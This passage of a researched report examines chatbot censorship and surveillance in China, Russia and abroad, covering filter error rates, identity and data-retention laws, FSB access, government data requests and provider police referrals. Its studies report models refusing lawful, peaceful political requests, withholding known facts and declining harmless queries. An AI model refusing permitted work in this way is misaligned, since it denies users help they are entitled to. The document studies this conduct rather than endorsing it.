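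It is uncertain how much of this providers do. The standard's translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that China can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly. That doubt probably applies less to the rules on political content. Pan and Xu describe compliance audits in which teams from the internet regulator concentrated on politically sensitive questions, and a campaign from April to July 2025 in which the regulator reported that several companies had tightened their filters. A provider might well fail to document consent for personal data in its training text, but neglecting political content would be riskier.

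### Why most flags would be wrong

Because prohibited questions are rare, a filter enforcing a rule like clause 6.5 can flag far more permitted questions than prohibited ones. In an invented example, a service receives one billion prompts a day, of which 1 in 10,000, or 100,000, are prohibited. The filter detects 90 per cent of these, or 90,000. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999.9 million prompts, or about 10 million. Only 90,000 of the roughly 10.1 million flags, or 0.9 per cent, are correct.

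A provider might accept this error rate if it only declines to answer flagged questions, since 99 per cent of harmless questions still get through. But the flags are a very poor basis for suspending anyone. Checking them by hand would take about 10,000 people, each reading 1,000 flagged questions a day.

Counting repeated flags solves the problem if the filter's mistakes are random. Suppose the service has 50 million users who each send 20 prompts a day, and all the prohibited prompts come from 10,000 people who send ten each. The service suspends anyone with five flags in a day. If each prompt from an innocent user has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the probability of five or more in a day is about 1.4 in a million. The rule would suspend around 70 innocent people and nearly all of the 10,000 offenders, so more than 99 per cent of suspensions would be correct. It would not catch people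 who ask a prohibited question once and stop.

A filter's real mistakes are unlikely to be random, because people return to the same subjects and a filter that misjudges a subject once will often misjudge it again. When Dai and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to repeat Wikipedia pages, it refused the page on the history of abortion in all 100 attempts but never refused the page on skilled workers.

Suppose that one user in 1,000, such as a historian of the Cultural Revolution, has a job or hobby that triggers the filter, and that the filter flags half of that user's harmless prompts. The average false alarm rate can still be 1 per cent. But nearly all of these 50,000 people will reach the threshold of five flags, and only about one suspension in six will be correct. Raising the threshold would not help, because the historian averages ten flags a day, more than the roughly nine a real offender gets.

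The provider would need to read the conversations or know more about the users to tell an offender from a historian. A government might not require this if it considers missing an offender much worse than suspending a historian's account.

### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones, some in 2023 and some in 2025. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, based on Human Rights Watch reports, events that censors had suppressed on social media, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They put every question to each model in 100 separate conversations. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 3 per cent.

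The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after the researchers excluded refusals. DeepSeek's answers completely missed the key facts about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu treat this as a form of censorship, though a weak model could also make such a mistake by accident.

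Two further comparisons suggest that political rules explain much of the gap in refusals. The Chinese models refused far less on 30 less sensitive topics, so their refusals were not just due to general caution or inability. Every model refused more in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models, so Chinese training text cannot be the whole explanation. ChatGLM, which refused least, predated China's chatbot rules, which took effect in August 2023, but its academic origin could be the reason instead. Pan and Xu say their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

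A model may withhold information it has, as DeepSeek did in the Gazzetta experiment on labour organising. A Chinese user could therefore learn less from a model that has more information than from one that has less.

Liu and colleagues ran the most careful test of which requests models refuse. They gave ten models (four American, four Chinese and two smaller open-weight ones) 216 lawful, peaceful political requests, written as if from an ordinary citizen. The requests covered 18 policies, such as pensions or a minimum wage. Some asked for help organising other people, for instance in a petition or strike, and others asked for help with research or writing that the person would do alone. Half supported the government and half opposed it. The team set each request in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government, so any difference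 between these versions comes from the setting rather than from the model's general caution.

The Chinese models refused 86.1 per cent of the requests set in China, 24.0 per cent of those set in foreign countries and 28.5 per cent of those set in invented places. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to do so for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

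Refusals also depended on whether the request involved organising people:

| Request to a Chinese model | Acting alone | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% refused | 53.7% refused |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% refused | 65.7% refused |

Chinese models were more likely to refuse to help organise a pro-government rally than to refuse to help an individual criticise the government. For matched non-political activities such as a charity book drive, organising raised refusals by only 8 percentage points. These results partly match the censorship of collective action that King and colleagues found on Chinese websites.

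Those censors mostly allowed criticism, but the Chinese models refused about 42 per cent of requests to criticise a government without organising anyone. That figure pools all three settings, so the rate for China alone is probably higher. The models could distinguish these requests from ones that involved organising people. When Liu and colleagues asked them only to classify the requests, the three that consistently agreed to do so labelled 95 per cent of the criticism-only requests correctly.

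It is unclear why the models refuse more than they seem to need to. Companies may be overcautious, as Microsoft perhaps was with Bing. General safety training or censored training text could also cause some of the extra refusals. Liu and colleagues could not separate these causes. Some refusals look accidental. For example, DeepSeek would not give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

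Liu and colleagues argue that filtering this broadly deprives the government of information about grievances and bad officials that it could get from tolerated criticism. Their argument is reasonable for public posts but less convincing for chatbots, since a provider that refuses a question can still store it.

The comparison with human censors is also limited because the studies of Chinese websites are more than a decade old, and deleting someone's post is not quite the same as declining to help write it. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, organising had about the same effect as in English, but the difference between China and foreign countries was about 42 points smaller. The models also deflected in 23 per cent of political answers, compared with 2 per cent in English. Counting deflections as refusals narrowed the difference between the languages but did not remove it.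 Rewording a refused request often produced an answer, so these restrictions will stop casual users more reliably than determined ones.

Still, the tests show that a domestic provider can block one request and answer another that differs only in the name of a city. The Chinese models cannot limit their refusals to what the state most wants refused, and the standard's 5 per cent limit on unnecessary refusals suggests that Chinese officials consider this a fault.

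Counting refusals also misses some of the control. In the test by Noels and colleagues, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused questions about Chinese political figures but often left out things that most other models mentioned. The evidence for omissions is weaker than for refusals, because the team judged what an answer should contain by what 80 per cent of a mostly Western group of models included. Wenxiaoyan also tended to give shorter answers, which leave out more even without censorship.

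### Foreign models and criticism of rulers

Foreign models restrict political answers too. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about speech, tested ten commercial models, including some from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The Board used seven kinds of request, including requests for critical pamphlets, limericks and reasons to join a protest. The requests concerned both governments that punish criticism, such as those of Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, and governments that allow it, such as those of Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States.

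The models refused an average of 34 per cent of requests when the target was a repressive government or leader, compared with 14 per cent for other targets, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions*. Tang reports that Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III, but not against the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or China's leader.

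The Board could not determine the cause, but it suggests that the models may have absorbed biases from their training data or that companies may have weighed legal risks. One of the ten models it examined was Chinese, so its averages do not describe American models alone. Liu and colleagues looked at American models separately and found the same tendency. The American models refused 22.9 per cent of the requests set in China and none of those set in foreign democracies.

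A Thai user who turns to an American chatbot to avoid Thai censorship may still get a refusal, even if the Thai government has done nothing. Foreign services are therefore not necessarily unfiltered, but they still differ from domestic ones. The American models helped with about three-quarters of the requests about China, while the Chinese models refused most of them. And when an American company's model declines to write a pamphlet criticising a ruler, that ruler does not learn who asked for it.

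### Whether the answer depends on who asks

None of these experiments compared users, so none could show whether a chatbot's political answers vary with the user's identity. Liu and colleagues sent every request as a new conversation with no history. The Oversight Board sent all of its requests from Australia, as *Chilling Political Dissent*, a commentary from the American think tank AEI, points out. The Board therefore could not tell whether a user in Bangkok would have received more refusals than one in Brisbane.

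There is some evidence that different groups of users get different answers. The tests in several languages show that the same model can answer Russian and Chinese speakers differently from English speakers. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, also found a division between Chinese models aimed at the domestic market and those aimed abroad. But neither difference depends on the provider knowing who the user is, since anyone can write in Chinese or pick another model.

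Pan and Xu tested the Chinese services by hand and found censorship that came closer to control of individual users. The services censored single answers, whole conversations, which they shut down and deleted, and accounts. Pan and Xu did not study how often accounts were suspended after repeated blocked questions. Such suspensions would affect an identifiable account, but they would be based on what its user had typed, as under clause 6.5, rather than on who the user was.

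A provider could easily treat individual users differently, since an instruction or filter can apply to a single account. To find out whether any provider does this, researchers would have to register accounts under different identities and ask the same questions from each, much as Citizen Lab compared WeChat accounts registered with Chinese and Canadian phone numbers. That is harder where each account requires a real person's verified identity.

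## Named accounts and stored conversations at domestic providers

A provider can restrict an account without knowing whose it is. To connect a question to a named person, someone has to combine records that usually belong to different organisations. Suppose the woman who asked about protest lawyers lives in China. She showed her identity card to buy a SIM card, so her telecom operator can match her phone number to her name. She used that number to open a chatbot account, so the AI company can match the number to the account and, through its log, to what she typed.

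Police can start from either a person's name or the stored conversations. If they already suspect someone, they can look up her phone number and ask the AI company for the account's history. If they want to know who has been asking about protest lawyers, and they have access to the company's records, they can search the logs for those questions and trace the accounts to names.

### From an identity card to a question

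In 2013, the Chinese Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Regulations on the Registration of Authentic Identity Information of Telephone Subscribers* required telecom operators to register the real identities of people taking out landlines, mobile numbers and wireless network cards. According to The East is Read's *Beijing's online ID initiative ignites debate*, people in China have also needed their identity card for most internet services since the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017. They usually prove their identity indirectly, by giving a phone number already registered in their name.

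Russia has been tightening the same link. According to the *TMT Legal Digest*, a review of 2025 by the Russian law firm ALRUD, one person may now hold no more than 20 SIM cards. Since January 2026, operators that verify customers' details poorly have faced fines of 300,000 to 500,000 rubles. The SIM limit is officially meant to curb phone fraud, but it also makes anonymous numbers harder to get.

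These records can still fail to identify the user. The operator's record names the subscriber, who may be the user's father or employer. The account shows whose login someone used, which does little to identify the user if a family shares a phone or a student borrows a friend's account. Some services have not required their own login. In September 2023, the Russian bank Sber opened its GigaChat chatbot to anyone on Telegram without asking for a Sber ID (www1.ru, 2023). Sber could recognise a returning Telegram account, but it did not have its own customer record for that person.

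A user who avoids logging in may still be identifiable. The provider may record the connection's internet address, which the telecom operator may be able to match to a line. People also identify themselves by what they write. www1.ru's *GigaChat Started Remembering Users* (2026) describes a feature that stores lasting facts about a user, such as profession and habits. If a student uses a friend's account for long enough, the stored facts may describe the student better than the friend.

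Sber does try to keep some personal data out of its records. Sberbank's *Пользовательское соглашение об использовании сервиса Умный поиск*, the user agreement for a search tool that other companies can put on their websites, forbids people to enter any personal data in a query, including their political views or health. But the ban relies on users to censor themselves, and it would not prevent anyone from tracing a query through an account or internet address. The agreement also sets no limit on how long the bank keeps queries.

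### China's rules for chatbot providers

China had an identity rule that covered chatbots before it had a law on generative AI. The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) took effect in January 2023. Article 23 defines "deep synthesis" to include question-and-answer dialogue as well as faked videos. Article 9 requires providers to verify users' real identities, for example by mobile number, identity card number or a state verification service.

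Article 9 bars providers from offering "information publication services" to anyone they have not verified. It has no similar ban for people who only ask questions in private, so a provider might argue that it can let unverified people try a chatbot, although the general duty to verify users would weaken that argument.

Article 10 requires providers to review users' input and the system's output, by machine or by hand, and to store the related network logs. When providers discover "illegal or negative" information, they must keep records, report it to the authorities and take measures against the user, such as warning them or closing their account. The article does not specify whether the logs must include the full text of every question.

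In April 2023 the Chinese central government proposed a separate law for generative AI, the *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). Article 9 repeated the requirement that users provide real identity information, as the Cybersecurity Law prescribes. The draft also had fairly strong privacy rules. Article 11 barred providers from profiling users based on their questions and from giving those questions to anyone else, unless other laws provided otherwise.

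The final version, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect that August without the identity article or the ban on profiling. The removal of the identity article does not by itself show that China had given up on named chatbot accounts.

The deep synthesis rules still apply, however. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, published by the law firm Latham & Watkins in July 2026, lists real-identity verification under those rules among the continuing duties of companies that offer AI companions. The Cybersecurity Law also requires real identities for internet access, phone service, messaging and publishing, and bars operators from serving people who refuse. The woman in the example would normally have identified herself to a phone or internet provider before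 she opened the chatbot.

Article 11 of the Interim Measures requires providers to keep users' questions and usage records confidential. Providers may not collect unnecessary personal information, "illegally" retain questions and records that identify the user, or "illegally" give them to others. Users can ask to see, correct or delete their personal information.

Because of the word "illegally", Article 11 bans a company from keeping or sharing identifiable conversations only when doing so would break the law. It sets no maximum period for keeping them, and it does not stop a company from keeping a record or giving it to the police when another law requires this.

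Article 14 requires providers to act against users they discover using the service for illegal activities. Providers can warn these users, limit what they can do, or suspend or end their access. They must also store the relevant records and report to the authorities. A provider could in principle delete most conversations quickly and still comply, as long as it kept the records of users it had caught.

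Article 14 would not clearly require the company to report the woman, because asking which lawyers take protest cases is not obviously illegal. The deep synthesis rules are broader because they also cover "negative" information. Neither rule requires a court to review the company's judgment of the user. The false-alarm arithmetic in the previous section suggests that a company that reported everyone its filters flagged would report many historians by mistake.

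Pan and Xu saw Chinese services shut down conversations and accounts, but a user has no obvious way to tell whether the company has also informed the authorities. Article 19 also requires providers to give inspecting departments the technical and data assistance they need, and Article 16 includes the police among the departments that supervise generative AI. However, Article 19 is mainly about checking how a company trains and runs its models. It requires inspectors to keep personal information confidential and does not set out a procedure for demanding one person's conversations.

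Rules that took effect in July 2026 go further for AI companions, which are services that offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins explain that users must supply information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact, and that the provider must contact that person if it detects a life-threatening situation such as suicidal intent. Users can copy and delete their chat history, and the company may not share it with third parties unless the user explicitly agrees or the law provides otherwise. The rules exclude ordinary question-answering services and work assistants. They are clearly meant to protect users, but a company can't comply without monitoring individual conversations and knowing whom to contact.

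### The national network identity service

In June 2023 China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, released a pilot app that gave people another way to prove their identity online. The government received more than 17,000 comments on the draft rules in 2024, according to the China Media Project. Six government departments issued the final rules in May 2025, and they took effect on 15 July 2025.

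CHRD and ARTICLE 19 (2025), two human rights groups, describe how people registered under the draft, using the ministry's app, their national identity card and a face scan. They then received an "internet code" (Wang's translation in *New measure to ensure online safety*, 2025), a string of letters and digits that does not openly contain any identity information. There is also an "internet certificate", which a person can give a company as proof of identity in place of a name or identity card number.

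China's national cyber ID service is voluntary (Lemos, 2025, *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns*). Nationality For All, which works on statelessness, says companies must serve people equally however they verify their identity. The trade publication Biometric Update reports that companies should not ask the service's users for additional identity information in readable form. The state platform may collect only what it needs for authentication.

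The service hides a person's identity from the company, but the state can still find it out:

| | Verification by phone number | Verification by network identity |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Phone number and questions | Code and questions |
| Telecom operator | Name behind the phone number | Plays no part in the verification |
| State identity platform | Plays no part in the verification | Name behind the code, and probably which services the person has signed in to |

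The last entry is an inference from how such systems usually work, since the platform has to answer a request from each service that checks someone. The platform does not need to see the woman's questions, and the rules do not give it access to them, so the police would still need the AI company's log to read them.

Supporters of the new service have a good point about privacy from companies. If a chatbot company leaked its records, a thief would find codes instead of names and phone numbers. CHRD and ARTICLE 19 warn that the service will further restrict free expression and make it harder to defend human rights. It would probably make only a modest difference to tracing a known chatbot account, because police can already do that through the phone-number system with help from the company and a telecom operator. It matters more for seeing a person's activity as a whole, since one government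 platform could build up a list of the services that person uses.

### SORM and Russia's register of online services

Russia's interception system, SORM, first covered telephone calls and later internet traffic as well. Telecom operators install equipment that gives the FSB, the domestic security service, direct access to the traffic on their networks. Encryption usually hides a chatbot user's questions from this equipment, so the FSB has to get them from the provider or the user's device.

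Russian law places providers in a category called "organisers of information dissemination". The legal definition, which the legal news site Mondaq reproduces, covers anyone who operates systems or software for receiving, transmitting, delivering or processing internet users' electronic messages. *Intellectual Property and Technology*, a page for clients by the Russian law firm BGP Litigation, warns that banks, clinics and online shops may fall under this very broad definition merely because customers can write to their support staff. The regulator Roskomnadzor keeps a register of the organisers it identifies.

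Registered services have to store records about their users' messages for longer than the messages themselves. Gorodissky's *Yarovaya Law and new data storage requirements*, another law firm's guide, gives six months for the contents of messages, whether text, voice or images, and one year for information about the messages and the users. Companies must give the FSB copies on request. ALRUD reports that the one-year period rose to three years on 1 January 2026. If a user sent a question to a registered service that month, the FSB could find out until January 2029 that the account had sent something, although the company could have deleted the text in July 2026.

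The FSB has also sought direct access to companies' systems, which would let it read records without requesting them one user at a time. The Bell, a Russian business news outlet, reported that several companies were ordered in 2019 to install equipment giving FSB officers continuous access to their systems, and to provide the keys to decode users' communications (The Moscow Times, 2020). In July 2023 the prime minister signed a decree giving the FSB round-the-clock remote access to the information systems of registered services, according to Meduza's *Russia’s FSB requests online services be required to collect and provide* (2023). With such access, officers could search for people they did not yet suspect, and the company might never learn whose records they had read.

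These duties also apply to foreign companies. By 2020 the register had more than 200 entries, including Telegram as well as the Russian social network VK and some Yandex services. But Yandex has its staff, offices and servers in Russia, and the FSB can take it to a Moscow court.

### Yandex's refusal

The FSB demanded round-the-clock remote access to data from the smart-home system run by Alisa, Yandex's AI assistant, which people use in an app and through smart speakers. In June 2025, a judge fined Yandex 10,000 rubles ($124) for not complying. Meduza's *Always listening* (2025) describes the case as the first of its kind in Russia. Alisa had more than 64 million users by October 2024, according to Yandex figures in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian tech giant fined for refusing to grant FSB round-the-clock access* (2025).

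According to www1.ru (2025), the FSB wanted user IDs, registration and login data, and information about changes to linked phone numbers and email addresses. These records connect an account to a person. The reported list does not mention the text or recordings of conversations, though a human rights lawyer told the Russian outlet Agentstvo that the FSB could use such access to listen to people's interactions with their speakers. It still might not hear everything in the room, since Yandex's developers maintain that the speakers send only commands addressed to Alisa to the company's servers. Meduza notes that tests by the internet freedom group Roskomsvoboda supported this in 2019.

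The case largely settles whether Alisa falls under the duties of registered services, since the FSB relied on the rules for storing and providing information and the court enforced its order. It is less clear whether GigaChat falls under them. A chatbot receives and processes users' messages, so it seems to fit the legal definition at least as well as a bank's support page does. But Roskomnadzor's register lists the services the regulator has brought under the rules, and whether GigaChat is on it is unconfirmed.

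In 2019, Yandex had already resisted giving the FSB keys to its email and file storage services. The Moscow Times' *FSB Seeks 24/7 Access to Yandex Smart Home System* (2025) mentions earlier fines over location data and private chats. In June 2023, a court fined the company 2 million rubles (about $24,000) for repeatedly failing to hand over user data. Yandex argued that Western sanctions had prevented it from buying the foreign equipment it needed to share the data, according to The Moscow Times (2023).

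Yandex has not publicly explained its refusal in the Alisa case, so it is unclear whether the company meant to protect its users. Industry sources told the business newspaper Vedomosti that providing access would be expensive and technically difficult, and that paying the fines was easier. The case shows that a domestic company may fail to carry out a lawful order for years. It also suggests that the Russian government had not pressed very hard, since a fine of $124 is trivial for Yandex and the law allows much harsher measures, including blocking a service.

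### What domestic companies hand over

Yandex has resisted permanent access, but it refuses only a minority of ordinary requests about individual users. Its *Transparency Report* counts 74,227 requests for user data from government agencies in the second half of 2025, of which the company refused 9,959, or 13 per cent. Nearly 88 per cent of all the requests concerned its taxi and food-delivery businesses, which record where people go and live. Another 4,618 concerned email, and 1,968 concerned Yandex ID, the login people use across its services.

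These figures do not list Alisa separately. They also exclude everything Yandex disclosed under Article 10.1 of the information law, which covers registered services, so they do not show the FSB's use of that power. Yandex states that it needs a court order to disclose the contents of correspondence and that Russian law forbids it to tell users about requests for their data.

Other Russian companies seem to be less selective. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025), a manager at the video platform Rutube told a forum in April 2025 that it passed users' internet addresses, email addresses and phone numbers to prosecutors, saying "we hand over everything". Rutube is not an AI service, but this is unusually direct evidence that a domestic platform supplies the details needed to identify an account holder.

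The evidence about chatbots is much weaker. Darbinyan (2025), in *How Russia’s New Internet Restrictions Work and How to Get Around Them*, states that Yandex and VK share data with the FSB and advises Russians not to ask Alisa about anything political. T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt*, an article on Russia's draft AI law, goes further, asserting that law enforcement can access the servers of companies such as Yandex and Sber. Neither gives a source for its claim. Both may be right, and Yandex's own figures confirm that it shares some data with the state. However, the Alisa fine suggests that the FSB did not have all the access it wanted in 2025.

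None of these laws, court cases or company figures identifies a Chinese or Russian user whose chatbot conversation the police obtained from the provider. The legal powers are clear in both countries, and a provider that keeps conversations under named accounts can produce them, but it is not clear how often the authorities ask. The lack of a named case is hard to interpret because Yandex may not notify its users and a Chinese company's report under Article 14 need not become public.

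### Whether data protection law helps

Domestic providers also have to obey domestic data protection law. China has had a Personal Information Protection Law since 2021, and the Interim Measures apply it to chatbots. Russia has its own personal data law as well as the court-order rule that Yandex describes. These laws may protect users from a company that wants to sell their conversations or an official who asks for them out of curiosity.

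Critics reply that the laws exempt state security. More exactly, the laws forbid unlawful disclosure, while other laws make disclosure to the security services lawful and often compulsory. China's Data Security Law, for instance, requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security agencies obtain data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The officials need approval first, but not necessarily from a court. In Russia, the information law that regulates online services also contains the duty to give the FSB stored messages.

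The right to delete data has a similar limit. Yandex received 287,377 deletion requests from users in the second half of 2025. If the law requires a registered service to keep messages for six months, the service presumably still has a message that a user deletes the next day, though deleting old conversations is still worthwhile.

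## What foreign providers hold and when governments can get it

A foreign AI company usually holds much the same records about its users as a domestic one. If the woman who asked about protest lawyers had used ChatGPT, OpenAI would have the conversation, her email address or phone number, her IP addresses and, if she subscribed, her payment details. Her government would find these records harder to get, but how much harder would depend on the company's policy, the law of its home country, and whether it has staff or servers that her police can reach.

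### What a company keeps and who else receives it

Lawyers divide these records into content and non-content data. Content is what the user typed or uploaded and what the chatbot answered. Non-content data is information about the account, such as a name, email address or payment record.

ChatGPT normally keeps a conversation until the user deletes it, and OpenAI then erases it within 30 days. Google keeps conversations with its Gemini chatbot for 18 months by default. Anthropic can keep conversations for up to five years, under consumer terms introduced in 2025, if the user lets it train models on them. A court can override these periods. In 2025 an American judge in a copyright case brought by the New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, and the order stayed in force for several months.

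Other companies may receive part of the record too. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) opened accounts on 20 popular chatbots, typed "pregnancy test near me" into each, and recorded what the browser sent out. Seventeen of the chatbots sent information to at least one outside company, though usually not the text of the conversation. Fifteen sent the conversation's web address or identifying number, which lets an advertiser recognise a conversation without reading it. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable parts of both the question and the answer to Clarity, a Microsoft tool that lets a site's owner replay a visit. Private modes, where available, greatly reduced the tracking.

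Each recipient is another company that a government can approach. SeaArt sent conversation identifiers to 12 destinations, including Yandex, which has to answer demands from Russian authorities. The Russian police would learn very little from an identifier alone. The test covered one question in one browser, and it could not detect anything the chatbot companies passed on from their own servers.

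### Ways for a government to get the records

The times below are rough estimates.

| Route | Speed | Legal test | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request to the foreign company | Days to weeks | The requesting country's law, the company's home law and its own policy | High in political cases |
| Treaty request through the company's home government | Often many months | The home country's law, applied by its officials and courts | High for speech offences, lower for serious crime |
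| Emergency request | Hours to days | The company must believe that someone's life or safety is at risk | High if the emergency is doubtful |
| Order to a local office or data centre | Days | Local law | Low if staff could go to prison |
| Search of the user's phone | Minutes, if it is unlocked | Local search law, or the owner's consent | The company has no say |

OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI 2026) requires American police to have at least a subpoena for non-content data and a warrant for content. The company may also answer a foreign government directly if the order would bind a company in that country and disclosure is consistent with American law, human rights norms and OpenAI's own policies. A Thai prosecutor investigating an insult to the king could probably meet the first condition but not the others. OpenAI notifies users before disclosing their data, unless the law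 forbids notice or the case is exceptional, such as an emergency. Yandex may not tell its users about requests.

American law gives foreign users some protection. The Stored Communications Act generally stops the companies it covers from giving content directly to foreign governments, though they may hand over account details. Whether the act covers chatbots is unsettled. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS, 2026) infers from one warrant application that at least one federal agent thinks it does. If a court ruled that it doesn't, the protection of foreign users' conversations would depend more on company policy.

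A government that OpenAI turns away can use a mutual legal assistance treaty, if it has one with the United States. It sends its evidence to the US Justice Department, which asks a US court for a warrant if the request meets US standards. A US presidential review group estimated in 2013 that this process took about ten months on average. OpenAI will preserve an account's data for 90 days on request and for another 90 on renewal, so the preservation period could end before the process does.

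The CLOUD Act, an American law of 2018, created a faster way for approved countries to get data from American companies. Britain and Australia have agreements that let them send orders about serious crimes directly to those companies. The act forbids orders that infringe freedom of speech and requires partner countries to meet human rights standards, so Russia and Iran would not qualify.

Governments can often get chatbot conversations most easily from the user's phone. TechSpot, summarizing a Washington Post review of 12 court cases that cited such conversations, describes a Missouri student who let officers search his phone after someone damaged 17 cars. They found that he had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could tell it was him.

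### Yahoo and Shi Tao

A foreign company with a local business can be as exposed to local orders as a domestic company. In April 2004 Shi Tao, a journalist in Changsha, China, used a Yahoo email account to send a New York website his notes on a government directive about how the media should handle the fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre. The Beijing state security bureau asked Yahoo's Chinese business for the account's registration details, login times, internet addresses and emails.

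Yahoo complied, and its records linked the account to a line at Shi's newspaper. A court cited those records in 2005 when it sentenced Shi to ten years in prison for revealing state secrets. He served more than eight years. Yahoo's lawyer told the US Congress in 2006 that the company had not known what the investigation was about, but the bureau's written request had mentioned state secrets. Yahoo later apologised to Shi's family.

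Yahoo argued that its Chinese employees could have faced criminal charges if they had refused. That is a fair defence of the employees, but it also shows why American ownership did not help Shi. The login records mattered because the police could get the email's text from other sources but needed to know who had sent it. A chatbot company that keeps its conversations abroad could still expose users in this way if its local office can look up accounts.

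### How often governments ask

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests for user data every six months. OpenAI's latest counts, in *Trust & transparency*, do not yet include how often it disclosed data.

| Company and period | Content requests (data disclosed) | Non-content requests (data disclosed) | Emergency requests (data disclosed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 (10) | 57 (43) | 1 (1) |
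| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 (62) | 224 (146) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 (2) | 20 (7) | 0 |

Government requests to OpenAI for content rose elevenfold in 18 months but are still rare for a service of its size. In the second half of 2025, Yandex received over six times as many requests about its login system alone as the table lists for OpenAI.

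OpenAI provided no data in about a third of the cases in late 2025, but some of these may have been requests for records it didn't have. Its table also leaves out national security orders, which American law lets companies report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 of them for that half-year.

Neither company breaks its figures down by country, so readers cannot tell how often a particular government, such as Thailand's or Turkey's, gets the user conversations it requests. This is a serious gap for the comparison with domestic providers. Google publishes figures by country, but they combine its services and do not list Gemini separately.

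### Warrants for conversations

American investigators obtained the first known federal warrant to OpenAI for user data while looking for the administrator of several child abuse websites, whom they knew only by a username. He had told an undercover agent that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from Star Trek. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains that the September 2025 warrant identified the user by this question, its approximate date and ChatGPT's replies. It demanded names, login details, session histories and internet addresses for April 2025. OpenAI apparently complied by providing a spreadsheet, according to Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*.

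Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly limited, since only one account was likely to match. She worries that police will later seek warrants to identify everyone who typed a certain question, as American police have already done with Google searches. Such a warrant could cover everybody who asked about protest lawyers in one city. OpenAI could object because its policy requires enough information to identify an account "unambiguously", but a judge might reject the objection. Google had received many similar warrants for location records, and ended them by no longer storing Android users' location history.

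Other warrants have followed. Best Lawyers, a legal publisher, reports that in June 2026 a Manhattan judge refused to quash a warrant for the ChatGPT records of a man charged with securities fraud. It also argues that a Supreme Court decision that month, *Chatrie v. United States*, weakens the government's claim that people give up their privacy by typing into a company's system. That would help people in the United States more than foreigners abroad, who generally cannot rely on the constitutional limits on searches.

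### When the company calls the police

A company can also read conversations on its own initiative and report a user. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software scans what users write and how they behave. Trained staff read the conversations it flags, along with the surrounding context, and pass the most serious on for further investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

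OpenAI used to apply a stricter test before reporting users to the police. In June 2025 it banned a Canadian user's account after its software and then its staff reviewed the conversations, but it did not tell the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". In February 2026 that user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge. Geist (2026) recounts in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa and threatened regulation. That month, OpenAI vice-president O'Leary (2026) wrote to the AI minister that the company had already loosened its criteria and would now report such an account. She also promised the Canadian police a direct point of contact.

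Canada got these commitments from OpenAI without owning any of the company or passing a law. It wanted to prevent killings, and many people would support the result. But a government with a large market and a different idea of what is dangerous could try the same approach. Geist thinks the companies should be more open about their decisions rather than simply report more people.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no baseline, so readers cannot tell whether referrals have increased. TechSpot describes a case in which OpenAI told the FBI that a Florida man, Darren Zhou, had repeatedly described plans to harm his former girlfriend. Police found that he had also been sending her anonymous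 messages. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

Anthropic has made similar reports. In October 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) described the arrest of another Florida user, who had allegedly told its chatbot Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office. She told investigators that she used Claude like a diary. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an earlier report to the San Francisco police about a man who had named Anthropic's chief executive as a target. He said he had been joking, and police had not charged him by early September. Brinsa complains that Anthropic has not published the threshold it used in either case.

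OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of child abuse material in the first half of 2026, about 160 times the number of government requests it received, and Anthropic sent 15,079. American law requires companies that find such material to report it to a national clearing house, which passes the reports to police.

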